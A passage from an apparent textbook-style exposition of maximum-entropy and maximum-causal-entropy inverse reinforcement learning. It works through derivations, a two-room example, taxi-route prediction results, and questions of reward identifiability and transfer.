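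The two rooms show the rule at work. Suppose the noisy demonstrator starts in A and pulls a lever twice. He can enter four sequences of rooms, and since he heads for B nine times in ten, he enters B 1.8 times on average. These three distributions all match that figure:

| Rooms entered | Two policies mixed | B first, then a possible slip | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
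| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| B, B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The left-hand distribution is the kind of mixture that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returned for the demonstrator. The highest-entropy distribution matches his actual behaviour because he errs independently and with the same probability at each pull. Another demonstrator who erred in streaks could have the same average of 1.8, and the rule would then give the same distribution, which would be wrong for him.

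### The reward as a set of multipliers

Let $\varphi(s)$ be the features of a state and $f(\tau) = \sum_t \varphi(s_t)$ their totals along a trajectory $\tau$. Let $\tilde f$ be the average of these totals over the demonstrations. If every action has a certain outcome, the problem is

$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

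To solve it, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint: a vector $\theta$ with one entry per feature, and a number $\eta$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. The Lagrangian is

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \eta\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \eta = 0$. Solving for $P(\tau)$, and choosing $\eta$ so that the probabilities sum to one, yields

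$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The sum $Z$ is the partition function. The exponent $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ equals $\sum_t \theta\cdot\varphi(s_t)$, which is the total reward of the trajectory if the reward of a state is $\theta\cdot\varphi(s)$. The multipliers $\theta$ are therefore reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e$, about 2.7.

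The reward in this problem arises from the matching constraints rather than being specified in advance. Its weights are the Lagrange multipliers of those constraints, and each one measures how strongly its constraint pulls behaviour away from picking trajectories at random. Maximum-entropy IRL is thus also a constrained optimisation, but its constraints apply to behaviour, whereas those of Ng and Russell apply to the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies the method to large populations of interacting agents, similarly describes it as selecting a policy, with the reward determined implicitly by the matching constraint.

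For the two lever pulls, a reward of 0 in A and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in B reproduces the right-hand column of the table. The four sequences have weights of 1, 9, 9 and 81, which sum to $Z = 100$. (The reward of the starting room is the same for all four, so it cancels.)

Ziebart's (2010) *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* gives a reason beyond Jaynes's intuition to prefer the highest-entropy distribution. Suppose an observer has to predict which sequence the demonstrator will follow and loses $-\log P(\tau)$ when the sequence is $\tau$. The logarithm of the highest-entropy distribution is linear in the feature totals, so an observer who uses it loses 0.65 on average whichever of the three columns describes the demonstrator. An observer who uses the left-hand column loses less on average if it is right, but has an infinite loss the first time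 the demonstrator enters B and then A. The highest-entropy distribution therefore minimises the worst-case average loss. This is a good reason to use it for prediction, but not a reason to believe that the demonstrator's own reward equals the multipliers.

### Fitting the weights

The derivation fixes the form of the distribution but not the value of $\theta$. Ziebart and his co-authors choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

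$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\sum_\tau f(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}/Z(\theta)$, which is the model's own expected feature totals. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau),$$

the observed totals minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the two match, so fitting by maximum likelihood solves the entropy problem as well. The second derivative is minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals, which makes $L$ concave, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum.

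In the two-room example, gradient ascent starts with both weights at zero. All four sequences are then equally likely, so the expected number of visits to B is 1, while the demonstrator averages 1.8. The gradient is $0.8$ for B and $-0.8$ for A. Ascent raises B's weight and lowers A's by equal amounts, and stops at about $1.10$ for B and $-1.10$ for A. The gap between the weights is again $\ln 9$.

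Because the learner matches the totals, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee on its performance still holds. With few demonstrations, the observed totals are uncertain. Ziebart and his co-authors cite Dudík and Schapire, who showed that allowing a margin of error in each total amounts to adding an L1 penalty on the weights, with a size set by the uncertainty. Ng and Russell used the same penalty because they preferred simple rewards, and its size was a matter of judgment.

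### Computing Z and the expected visits

Computing the gradient requires an average over all trajectories, and there are too many to list. Two levers and 50 pulls give about $10^{15}$. But trajectories share continuations, so a dynamic program can sum them in groups.

Let $Z_n(s)$ be the sum of exponentiated rewards over every way of continuing from $s$ with $n$ pulls left, counting each room's reward on entry. A backward pass computes it:

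1. Set $Z_0(s) = 1$ for every state.
2. For $n = 1, 2, \dots$ set $Z_n(s) = \sum_a e^{r(s')} Z_{n-1}(s')$, where $s'$ is the state to which $a$ leads.
3. The probability of action $a$ with $n$ pulls left is its share of that sum, $e^{r(s')} Z_{n-1}(s')/Z_n(s)$.

A forward pass then starts with all probability on the first state, spreads it through the states using these action probabilities, and adds up the expected visits to each state over time. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals.

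With rewards of 0 and $\ln 9$, $Z_1 = 1 + 9 = 10$ in both rooms when one pull remains, and $Z_2 = 1\times 10 + 9\times 10 = 100$ when two remain. The probability of heading for B at the first pull is $90/100$. The forward pass gives a probability of 0.9 of being in B after each pull, so the expected number of visits to B is 1.8 and the gradient is zero.

Each pass handles every transition once per time step, so the number of multiplications is the number of transitions times the trajectory length. For two rooms and 50 pulls, that is 200 multiplications instead of a sum over $10^{15}$ sequences. However, the program has to run again each time the weights change, and once per destination if the demonstrations have different destinations.

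*Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses a simpler variant for trips with a known start and goal. One pass sums the weights of all paths from the start to each road, and another sums the weights of all paths from each road to the goal. The expected use of a road is the product of these two sums and the road's own weight, divided by the total weight of all paths from start to goal.

If trajectories may be of any length, $Z$ can be infinite even when every reward is negative. For example, if every junction offers two onward roads, the number of paths doubles with each extra road, so the sum diverges when each road costs less than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Ziebart and his co-authors show that the sum converges at the fitted weights if the demonstrations all finish, but a step of gradient ascent may still reach weights where it diverges.

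Like the linear programs, this algorithm needs known dynamics. A map provides them for roads, but a robot arm pushing objects of unknown weight has no equivalent, so guided cost learning estimates $Z$ from samples instead.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and his co-authors developed the method with road navigation in mind. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted them to a road network with over 300,000 segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

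Each path had 22 feature totals: miles of road by type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of the different kinds of turn. The destination was a state that ended the trip. The researchers assumed that drivers weigh features the same way wherever they are going, so they could learn one set of weights from all trips. During training they summed over a restricted class of reasonably good paths, which saved time and kept circular routes out of $Z$.

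The test was to predict the route from its start and destination. The researchers compared the method with the fastest route by estimated travel time, with maximum margin planning, and with an action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir had used, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$. They tested this last model with both its most probable path and the path with the lowest learned cost.

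| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% right | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The differences are statistically significant at the 1% level but modest. Maximum entropy gets 2 more routes in 100 nearly right than the best action-based version, and about 6 more than maximum margin planning. The gap in log-probability is more substantial. In a typical case, the maximum-entropy model assigns nearly three times as much probability to the real route, which matters for a system that has to judge how likely a driver is to meet a closed road ahead.

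The action-based model resembles the maximum-entropy model but treats branching differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model compares only the best route starting on each first road, so it gives each road a probability of 50%. The route on its own road therefore gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, so the shared road gets two thirds. Ziebart and his co-authors regard the first result as a defect, known in machine learning as label bias, because equally good routes should be equally likely. The taxi data favour the maximum-entropy model by a small margin, though one could object that a driver at a junction may not count the routes that start on each road.

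*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, traffic reports, and a separate feature for every road segment. The share of predicted routes that were at least 90% correct rose to 61.0%, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route and about 30% for models that copy the most frequent turn on the way to a destination. The model was also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the improvement comes partly from more data. At 55,725 junctions with a real choice, it predicted the next turn correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on recently travelled roads.

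All these tests measure prediction. The learned costs look plausible, with a fixed 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment, but nobody knew the drivers' true costs, so we can't tell whether the method recovered them. The method's advantage was also smaller where behaviour was less goal-directed. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, modelled a day's sequence of activities for 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Its model needed an average of 118.3 bits to encode a day, against 122.6 for a simple model of which activity follows which, even though the first model also used each person's demographic details.

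### When outcomes are random

A road network is almost free of chance: a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For actions with random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of the transitions in it:

$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t).$$

Ziebart and his co-authors offered this formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it is very inaccurate otherwise.

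Suppose an agent can take a safe action that returns 1, or a gamble that returns 4 or −4 with equal chance and so averages 0. The safe trajectory has weight $e^1 \approx 2.72$, winning the gamble has weight $\tfrac12 e^4 \approx 27.30$, and losing it has weight $\tfrac12 e^{-4} \approx 0.01$. The trajectory model assigns the gamble probability $27.31/30.03$, or about 0.91.

Nearly all of that probability is on winning. In the model, the agent gambles and wins 91% of the time and gambles and loses 0.03% of the time. No agent could do this, because the coin is fair and even an agent that always gambles wins only half the time. The error comes from normalising over whole trajectories, which lets a high return outweigh the odds. The weight of a win is $e^{4 - \ln 2}$, as if the agent could choose the outcome of the coin by giving up $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ of reward. *Modeling Interaction via the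 Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes the flaw in the same way, as an agent giving up reward to ignore the randomness of the world.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example in which a shortcut is equally likely to lead to a goal worth 1 or a state worth −100, while a longer path always reaches the goal. With a low enough discount factor, the trajectory model prefers the shortcut.

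This also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the observer knows that the safe action returns 1 but not that the gamble's stakes are 4, and watches an agent who gambles 27% of the time. The trajectory model fits this best with stakes of zero, because with any larger stakes it would predict more gambling than the observer saw. The observer would therefore conclude that the agent doesn't care whether he wins or loses.

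In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) prove that the 2008 formula exactly solves a slightly different problem. Among the distributions that match the feature totals, it gives the one closest (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) to the distribution that the dynamics alone would produce. This removes the heuristic step from the derivation, but the gamble still comes out at 0.91 because the closest distribution can change the coin's odds. They also found that the published dynamic programs compute the expected visits only approximately when outcomes are random, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and that an exact version recovers better rewards. The computation this version needs grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length, or linearly if shorter demonstrations are padded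 to equal length.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey repaired the model by changing what the entropy measures. The entropy of a trajectory splits into two parts, the randomness of the agent's actions and the randomness of the transitions. An agent controls only the first, so rewarding the second pushes the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy keeps the first part alone:

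$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

"Causal" means that each action may depend on the states up to that moment but not on later ones. The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Because the search is over policies and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, the coin stays fair.

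Attaching multipliers $\theta$ to the matching constraints turns this into a planning problem in which the agent maximises its reward $\theta\cdot\varphi$ plus the entropy of its own actions. The solution follows by working backwards from the end. Suppose that $Q(a)$ is the best total, of reward and later entropy, that an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in some state. The agent then has to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \log\pi(a)]$. Writing $\pi^*(a) = e^{Q(a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(b)}$, a line of algebra gives

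$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \log \pi(a)] = \log\sum_a e^{Q(a)} \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and vanishes only if the two are equal, so the best choice is $\pi^*$, and the value of the state is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. Repeating this for every state and step gives the soft Bellman equations:

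$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)},$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)}.$$

These are the ordinary Bellman equations with the maximum over actions replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a "soft" maximum that exceeds the true one by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. They define the soft-optimal policy, which gives every action a positive probability and assigns higher probability to better actions.

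The average over next states is now outside the exponential. The gamble is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot(-4) = 0$ and the safe action is worth 1, so the soft-optimal agent gambles with probability $1/(1+e)$, about 0.27. This probability is the same for any stakes that balance, so the observer correctly learns nothing about the stakes from the agent's choices, whereas the estimate under the trajectory model was zero.

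The temperature $\alpha$, which is the weight on entropy, has been 1 so far. For a general temperature, the policy uses $Q^{\text{soft}}/\alpha$ in place of $Q^{\text{soft}}$, and the value changes to match. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the agent gambles about once in 22,000 times, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero the equations return to the ordinary ones.

If the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting, both models give the same distribution over trajectories, and $\log Z$ is the soft value of the starting state. This is why methods that start from the simpler trajectory formula, such as guided cost learning, assume deterministic dynamics.

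### The dual problem

To find the weights, one minimises the dual function, which Gleave and Toyer derive in full. With $s_0$ as the starting state and $\mu_E$ as the demonstrator's discounted feature expectations, it is

$$g(\theta) = V^{\text{soft}}_\theta(s_0) - \theta\cdot\mu_E.$$

The first term is the maximum reward plus entropy that any policy can obtain when the reward is $\theta\cdot\varphi$. The second is the reward the demonstrator obtains. Without the entropy, their difference is a constant multiple of the duality gap that Kim and colleagues require to be zero.

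With entropy added, the zero reward no longer ties for the lowest $g$, because a random agent is a poor description of a demonstrator who heads for B nine times in ten. In the two rooms, starting from A with a discount of 0.9, the zero reward gives a soft value of $\ln 2/0.1 \approx 6.93$, since an agent with no reward to gain pulls levers at random and collects only entropy. The noisy demonstrator earns 0, so $g = 6.93$. A reward under which B is better by the right amount brings $g$ down to 3.25, the causal entropy of the demonstrator's own policy.

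The gradient of $g$ equals the soft-optimal policy's expected feature totals minus the demonstrator's. Each step of the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward to obtain its expected visits, and raises the weight of each feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the policy does. The method therefore solves a planning problem at every step, as maximum margin planning does.

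Gleave and Toyer prove that, for a reward linear in the features, this descent moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent on the suitably discounted likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. The proof assumes that outcomes in the demonstrations occur as often as the dynamics predict, which is only approximately true of a finite set of demonstrations. The likelihood still makes sense when a neural network replaces the linear reward, but the entropy argument no longer applies because there are no fixed features to match. Gleave and Toyer instead justify the method by observing that it still seems to work well in practice.

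### The noisy demonstrator again

For the demonstrator who pulls the wrong lever a tenth of the time, exact constraints left nothing except $r_A = r_B$. The soft Bellman equations do better. Both rooms offer the same two destinations, so the soft value of a room is its own reward plus a term common to both, and $V^{\text{soft}}(B) - V^{\text{soft}}(A) = r_B - r_A$. The two levers in a room differ only in where they lead, so their $Q$-values differ by $0.9\,(r_B - r_A)$. This difference is the log-odds of the two levers under a soft-optimal policy. The demonstrator's odds are nine to one, hence

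$$0.9\,(r_B - r_A) = \ln 9, \qquad r_B - r_A = \frac{\ln 9}{0.9} \approx 2.44.$$

This is slightly more than the $\ln 9$ in the two-pull example because the reward now arrives one step after the pull and the discount shrinks it.

The estimate changes smoothly with the demonstrator's error rate. It is 0 at an error rate of one half, 5.1 at one in a hundred, and 15.4 at one in a million. With no errors it is infinite, because the likelihood of a perfect record keeps rising as B becomes more attractive and so has no maximum. The same happens if the demonstrator is noisy but makes no mistake in a short recording. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite, but the penalty then determines how strong the inferred preference is.

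Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that this demonstrator's error rate reflects the strength of their preference for B rather than clumsiness. The estimated reward gap scales with the temperature, so at $\alpha = 2$ the same lever pulls imply a gap of 4.88. At a given temperature, a clumsy person who strongly prefers B and a steady person who mildly prefers it will get the same estimate if they err equally often.

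Economists interpret the same formula differently. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each option carries a random extra payoff that the chooser sees and the observer doesn't. For one particular distribution of these payoffs, the choice probabilities match those of a soft-optimal policy, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two frameworks nearly isomorphic. On this reading, the demonstrator never errs, and he pulls the lever to A a tenth of the time because the extra payoff makes it his best option at that moment.

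Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested their method on five simulated attempts to hover a helicopter, each 100 time steps long, by a controller that took noisy versions of the optimal actions. Maximum margin planning did poorly, because no cost function made the demonstrated feature totals optimal. The best controller for the cost that maximum causal entropy recovered did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better, as one would hope. But this was an easy test, because the simulated pilot's noise was close to the kind that the method assumes.

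They also compared the causal model with the trajectory model in a three-agent pursuit game on a four-by-four grid, where moves could fail at random. In each of six settings, they trained both models on five sequences of 40 moves and tested them on another. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better.

### What is unique

Ziebart, Maas and their co-authors wrote in 2008 that their approach "cleanly resolves ambiguities" in earlier ones. This is true of behaviour, because exactly one of the many distributions over trajectories that match a demonstrator's feature totals has the highest entropy. Likewise, the policy that matches these totals with the highest causal entropy is unique, at least in the states that the agent can reach.

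It does not hold for the reward in general. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey were more careful in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an extended abstract that preceded the paper of the same title. They promised a policy that earns nearly what the demonstrator earns under his unknown reward, even if the data cannot reveal that reward. Snoswell and colleagues write that matching the totals leads to unique reward parameters, but in the trajectory model the weights are unique only if no nonzero weighted combination of the features has the same total on every trajectory. The two-room example fails this condition because visits to A and visits to B always add up to the number of pulls, so gradient ascent fixed only the gap between the two rewards, and the starting point determined their level.

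The class of rewards that the observer allows matters far more than the reward's level. The gap of 2.44 depends on the assumption that the demonstrator cares only about rooms. If he may also care about levers, the same soft-optimal policy results from a reward of $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for pulling the lever that leads to B, $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ for pulling the other one, and zero for being in either room. Under this second reward, every room has a soft value of zero. Any recording is equally likely under both rewards, so more data from these two rooms will not separate them. But if someone rewired the levers, an agent trained on the second reward would still favor the lever that used to lead to B.

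Limiting the reward to a few features can restore uniqueness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a reward but face different dynamics. If a matrix built from the features and both sets of dynamics has full rank, least squares recovers the feature weights from the two policies. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that without such a restriction on the reward, a single soft-optimal policy determines the reward only once the value function is also fixed.

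## What maximum entropy leaves undetermined

In the two-room example, a reward on rooms and a reward on levers fit the noisy demonstrator equally well. Other rewards fit too, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, describes every reward that makes a given policy soft-optimal in a known environment.

### One reward for every value function

Take a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, a known environment and a known temperature $\alpha$. If $\pi$ is soft-optimal, then $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)$. Writing out $Q^{\text{soft}}$, calling the value function $v$ and solving for the reward gives

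$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Their first theorem states that $v$ can be any function of the state. For each choice of $v$, this is the only reward that makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value function.

The derivation already shows that no other reward will do. To see that this one works, insert it into the soft Bellman equations with $v$ as the value of the next state. The terms in $v(s')$ cancel and leave $Q(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. Hence

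$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha} = v(s) + \alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = v(s),$$

so $v$ solves the equations and $\pi$ is the policy that goes with it. It remains to exclude a second solution $V$. Subtracting the two solutions gives

$$V(s) - v(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{\gamma}{\alpha}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,[V(s')-v(s')]\Big).$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average, so it lies between $\gamma$ times the smallest difference and $\gamma$ times the largest. With $\gamma<1$, the equation can hold in every state only if all the differences are zero.

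Counting degrees of freedom gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward on state-action pairs has $nk$ entries. The policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ independent combinations of them, since the probabilities in each state sum to one, so $n$ degrees of freedom remain, one per state. In the two rooms, the reward has four entries, the policy fixes two combinations of them, and two degrees of freedom remain. Unlimited data would not remove them, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows $\pi$ exactly.

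Economists knew this earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar on dynamic discrete choice. Two rewards on state-action pairs produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a potential-shaping term, averaged over the next state. If the observer knows the temperature, shaping is therefore the only ambiguity, whereas an ordinary optimal policy leaves others, including the reward's scale. If the temperature is unknown, the scale is undetermined here too.

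Rewards that fit the data equally well can still agree on some predictions. Suppose someone adds a known fee to one of the levers without changing the dynamics. The rewards that fitted before still differ only by shaping, so they all predict the same new behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Kalouptsidi and others on which predictions of this kind are determined even when the reward isn't. If the dynamics change, rewards that fitted equally well before can predict different behaviour.

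### Rewiring the levers

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which the same survey offers as an example of a trivial estimate that fits behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward. Dividing this reward by $\alpha$ and exponentiating gives $\pi(a\mid s)$, which sums to one over actions in every state, so a soft value function of zero solves the soft Bellman equations whatever the dynamics are. A soft-optimal agent trained on this reward therefore reproduces the demonstrator's policy in any environment, as behaviour cloning would.

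Suppose room A is rewired so that the old "switch" lever leaves the agent in A and the old "stay" lever takes it to B, while room B keeps its wiring. Under the true reward on rooms, the value gap is still 2.44, and the agent pulls the old "stay" lever and moves to B with probability 0.9. Under the reward $\log\pi$, it still pulls the old "switch" lever with probability 0.9, so it moves to B with probability only 0.1. It needs ten pulls on average to get there instead of about 1.1, and it spends 32% of its discounted time in B instead of 81%. Without the entropy bonus, an agent with reward $\log\pi$ always pulls the old "switch" lever and never leaves A.

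Other choices of $v$ give other predictions. With half the true gap between $v(B)$ and $v(A)$, the agent heads for B with probability 0.66 after the rewiring. Widening or reversing the gap can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and all of these rewards fit the recordings from the original rooms equally well. The choice also matters in practice. Cao and his co-authors argue that guided cost learning generally returns a reward whose value function is the same in every state, which is the $\log\pi$ kind.

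### How much of the reward transfer requires

A reward that fits the demonstrator can give the wrong policy after even a small change in the dynamics. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this for demonstrators who maximise reward plus a regulariser, such as entropy, while keeping to safety constraints. For any neighbourhood of the training dynamics, however small, all the rewards that fit the demonstrator give the correct policy for every dynamics in that neighbourhood and every setting of the safety limits if and only if each differs from the true reward by only a constant. The proof uses two sets of dynamics in the neighbourhood such that only the true reward, up to a constant, gives the correct policy in both.

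But "correct" here means exactly correct. Suppose that the lever from A to B sticks one time in a hundred and leaves the agent where it was. The agent then pulls that lever 89.96% of the time under the true reward and 90% under $\log\pi$. If the lever sticks half the time, the figures are 87% and 90%. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every small change, but it doesn't show that small changes do much damage. In this example the damage is slight until the levers are swapped altogether.

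The guarantee therefore requires knowing the reward up to a constant. The theorem of Cao et al. leaves $n$ numbers free, and the constant accounts for one of them, so the observer must determine the other $n-1$ from assumptions about the reward or from further observations.

### Restricting the reward

The usual assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Then the formula for $r(s,a)$ must give the same number for every action, and comparing any action $a$ with a fixed action $a_0$ yields

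$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a_0)\big]\,v(s').$$

The observer knows everything in these equations except $v$. Each of the two rooms gives one equation for the single unknown, the gap $v(B)-v(A)$, and both give 2.44. This agreement is a partial check on the assumption. If the demonstrator headed for B nine times in ten from A but stayed in B only eight times in ten, the first equation would give 2.44 and the second 1.54. No reward on rooms would then explain his behavior, and the observer would have to conclude that he cares about levers too, or that he is not soft-optimal. For such cases, Cao et al. suggest a least-squares solution, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible. The check can't detect a demonstrator whose true reward is $\log\pi$, because he behaves exactly like one who is rewarded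 for being in room B.

When a solution exists, it determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the constant functions are the only $v$ that make the right-hand side zero for every state and action. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition on the transition graph. Two states are linked if some state has one action leading to the first and another leading to the second, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is identifiable exactly when all states are linked. The same holds for random dynamics if the number of independent actions in each state equals the number of possible next states.

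The condition can fail, for example, in a building with two rooms on the ground floor and two upstairs, where every lever takes the person to a room on the other floor. With a discount of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of both ground-floor rooms and subtracting 1.11 from that of both upstairs rooms doesn't change the person's behaviour, because the changes cancel over time, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting floor. No amount of observation can therefore show whether he prefers the ground floor, since he never gets to choose between floors.

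A second way to restrict the reward is to write it as a weighted sum of a few known features. The previous section mentioned a rank test for two demonstrators; Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give one for a single demonstrator. An observer who knows the dynamics can run it before collecting any data. It checks whether any nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term, or a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. If none is, the demonstrator's policy determines the weights exactly. In the two-room example, the single feature "the agent is in B" passes the test, and its weight is 2.44. Using one feature for each room fails, but only because the two features add to a constant.

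The economists' device is an anchor action. The observer declares that in each state he already knows the reward of one particular action. In the study of bus-engine replacement by John Rust that this literature often uses as its example, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. One known reward per state is just enough to fill the gap. If the anchor action $a_s$ has reward zero, the soft Bellman equations reduce to

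$$v(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,v(s') - \alpha\log\pi(a_s\mid s),$$

which is an ordinary linear equation with one solution, and the rest of the reward follows from $v$.

The literature does not agree on how much the anchor assumes. Kang calls it a normalization that rules out no behaviour, since any policy that gives each action some probability has a reward satisfying it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can spoil predictions about a changed environment. Both statements are true, and the second matters more to anyone who wants transfer. Suppose an observer sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both rooms. The equation then gives $v(A) = 23.0$ and $v(B) = 1.05$, and the recovered reward is 22 for leaving A and −22 for leaving B. This reward reproduces the demonstrator's pulls perfectly. After the rewiring,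 the lever that used to lead out of A still has a reward of 22 but now leaves the agent in A, so the agent pulls it repeatedly and practically never goes to B.

### Watching the same demonstrator twice

Extra observations are safer than extra assumptions, if one can get them. Suppose that the same reward, at the same temperature, produces a policy $\pi$ in one environment and $\tilde\pi$ in another, which may differ in its dynamics $\tilde P$, its discount $\tilde\gamma$ or both. Each policy gives the reward in terms of its own value function. Setting the two expressions equal yields

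$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s') - v(s) + \tilde v(s).$$

The system has $nk$ equations, one for each state-action pair, and $2n$ unknowns. Cao et al. call the two environments value-distinguishing if the same equations with zero on the left have no solution in which both $v$ and $\tilde v$ vary with the state. They prove in their second theorem that two such environments determine the reward up to a constant, provided some reward fits both policies.

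The original two rooms and the version with A rewired are value-distinguishing. Because nothing has changed in B and the demonstrator behaves there as before, $v$ and $\tilde v$ must agree in both rooms. In A he now pulls the other lever nine times in ten. The equation for the old lever becomes $\ln 9 = 0.9\,[v(B)-v(A)]$, so the gap is 2.44, which determines the reward on rooms. If he had valued the lever itself, he would have kept pulling the old one, and the equations would have given a gap of zero.

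An observer can also tell these rewards apart without any rewiring, by watching the demonstrator at different discounts. With a discount of 0.5, a demonstrator rewarded for being in room B heads there only 77% of the time, because the reward arrives one step after he pulls the lever. A demonstrator rewarded for pulling the lever gets his reward at once, so he pulls it 90% of the time at any discount. In the two-floor building, no pair of discounts reveals the preference between floors, so the observer needs a second environment in which some lever lets the person stay on his floor. For a continuous variable with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, however, two different discounts are always enough.

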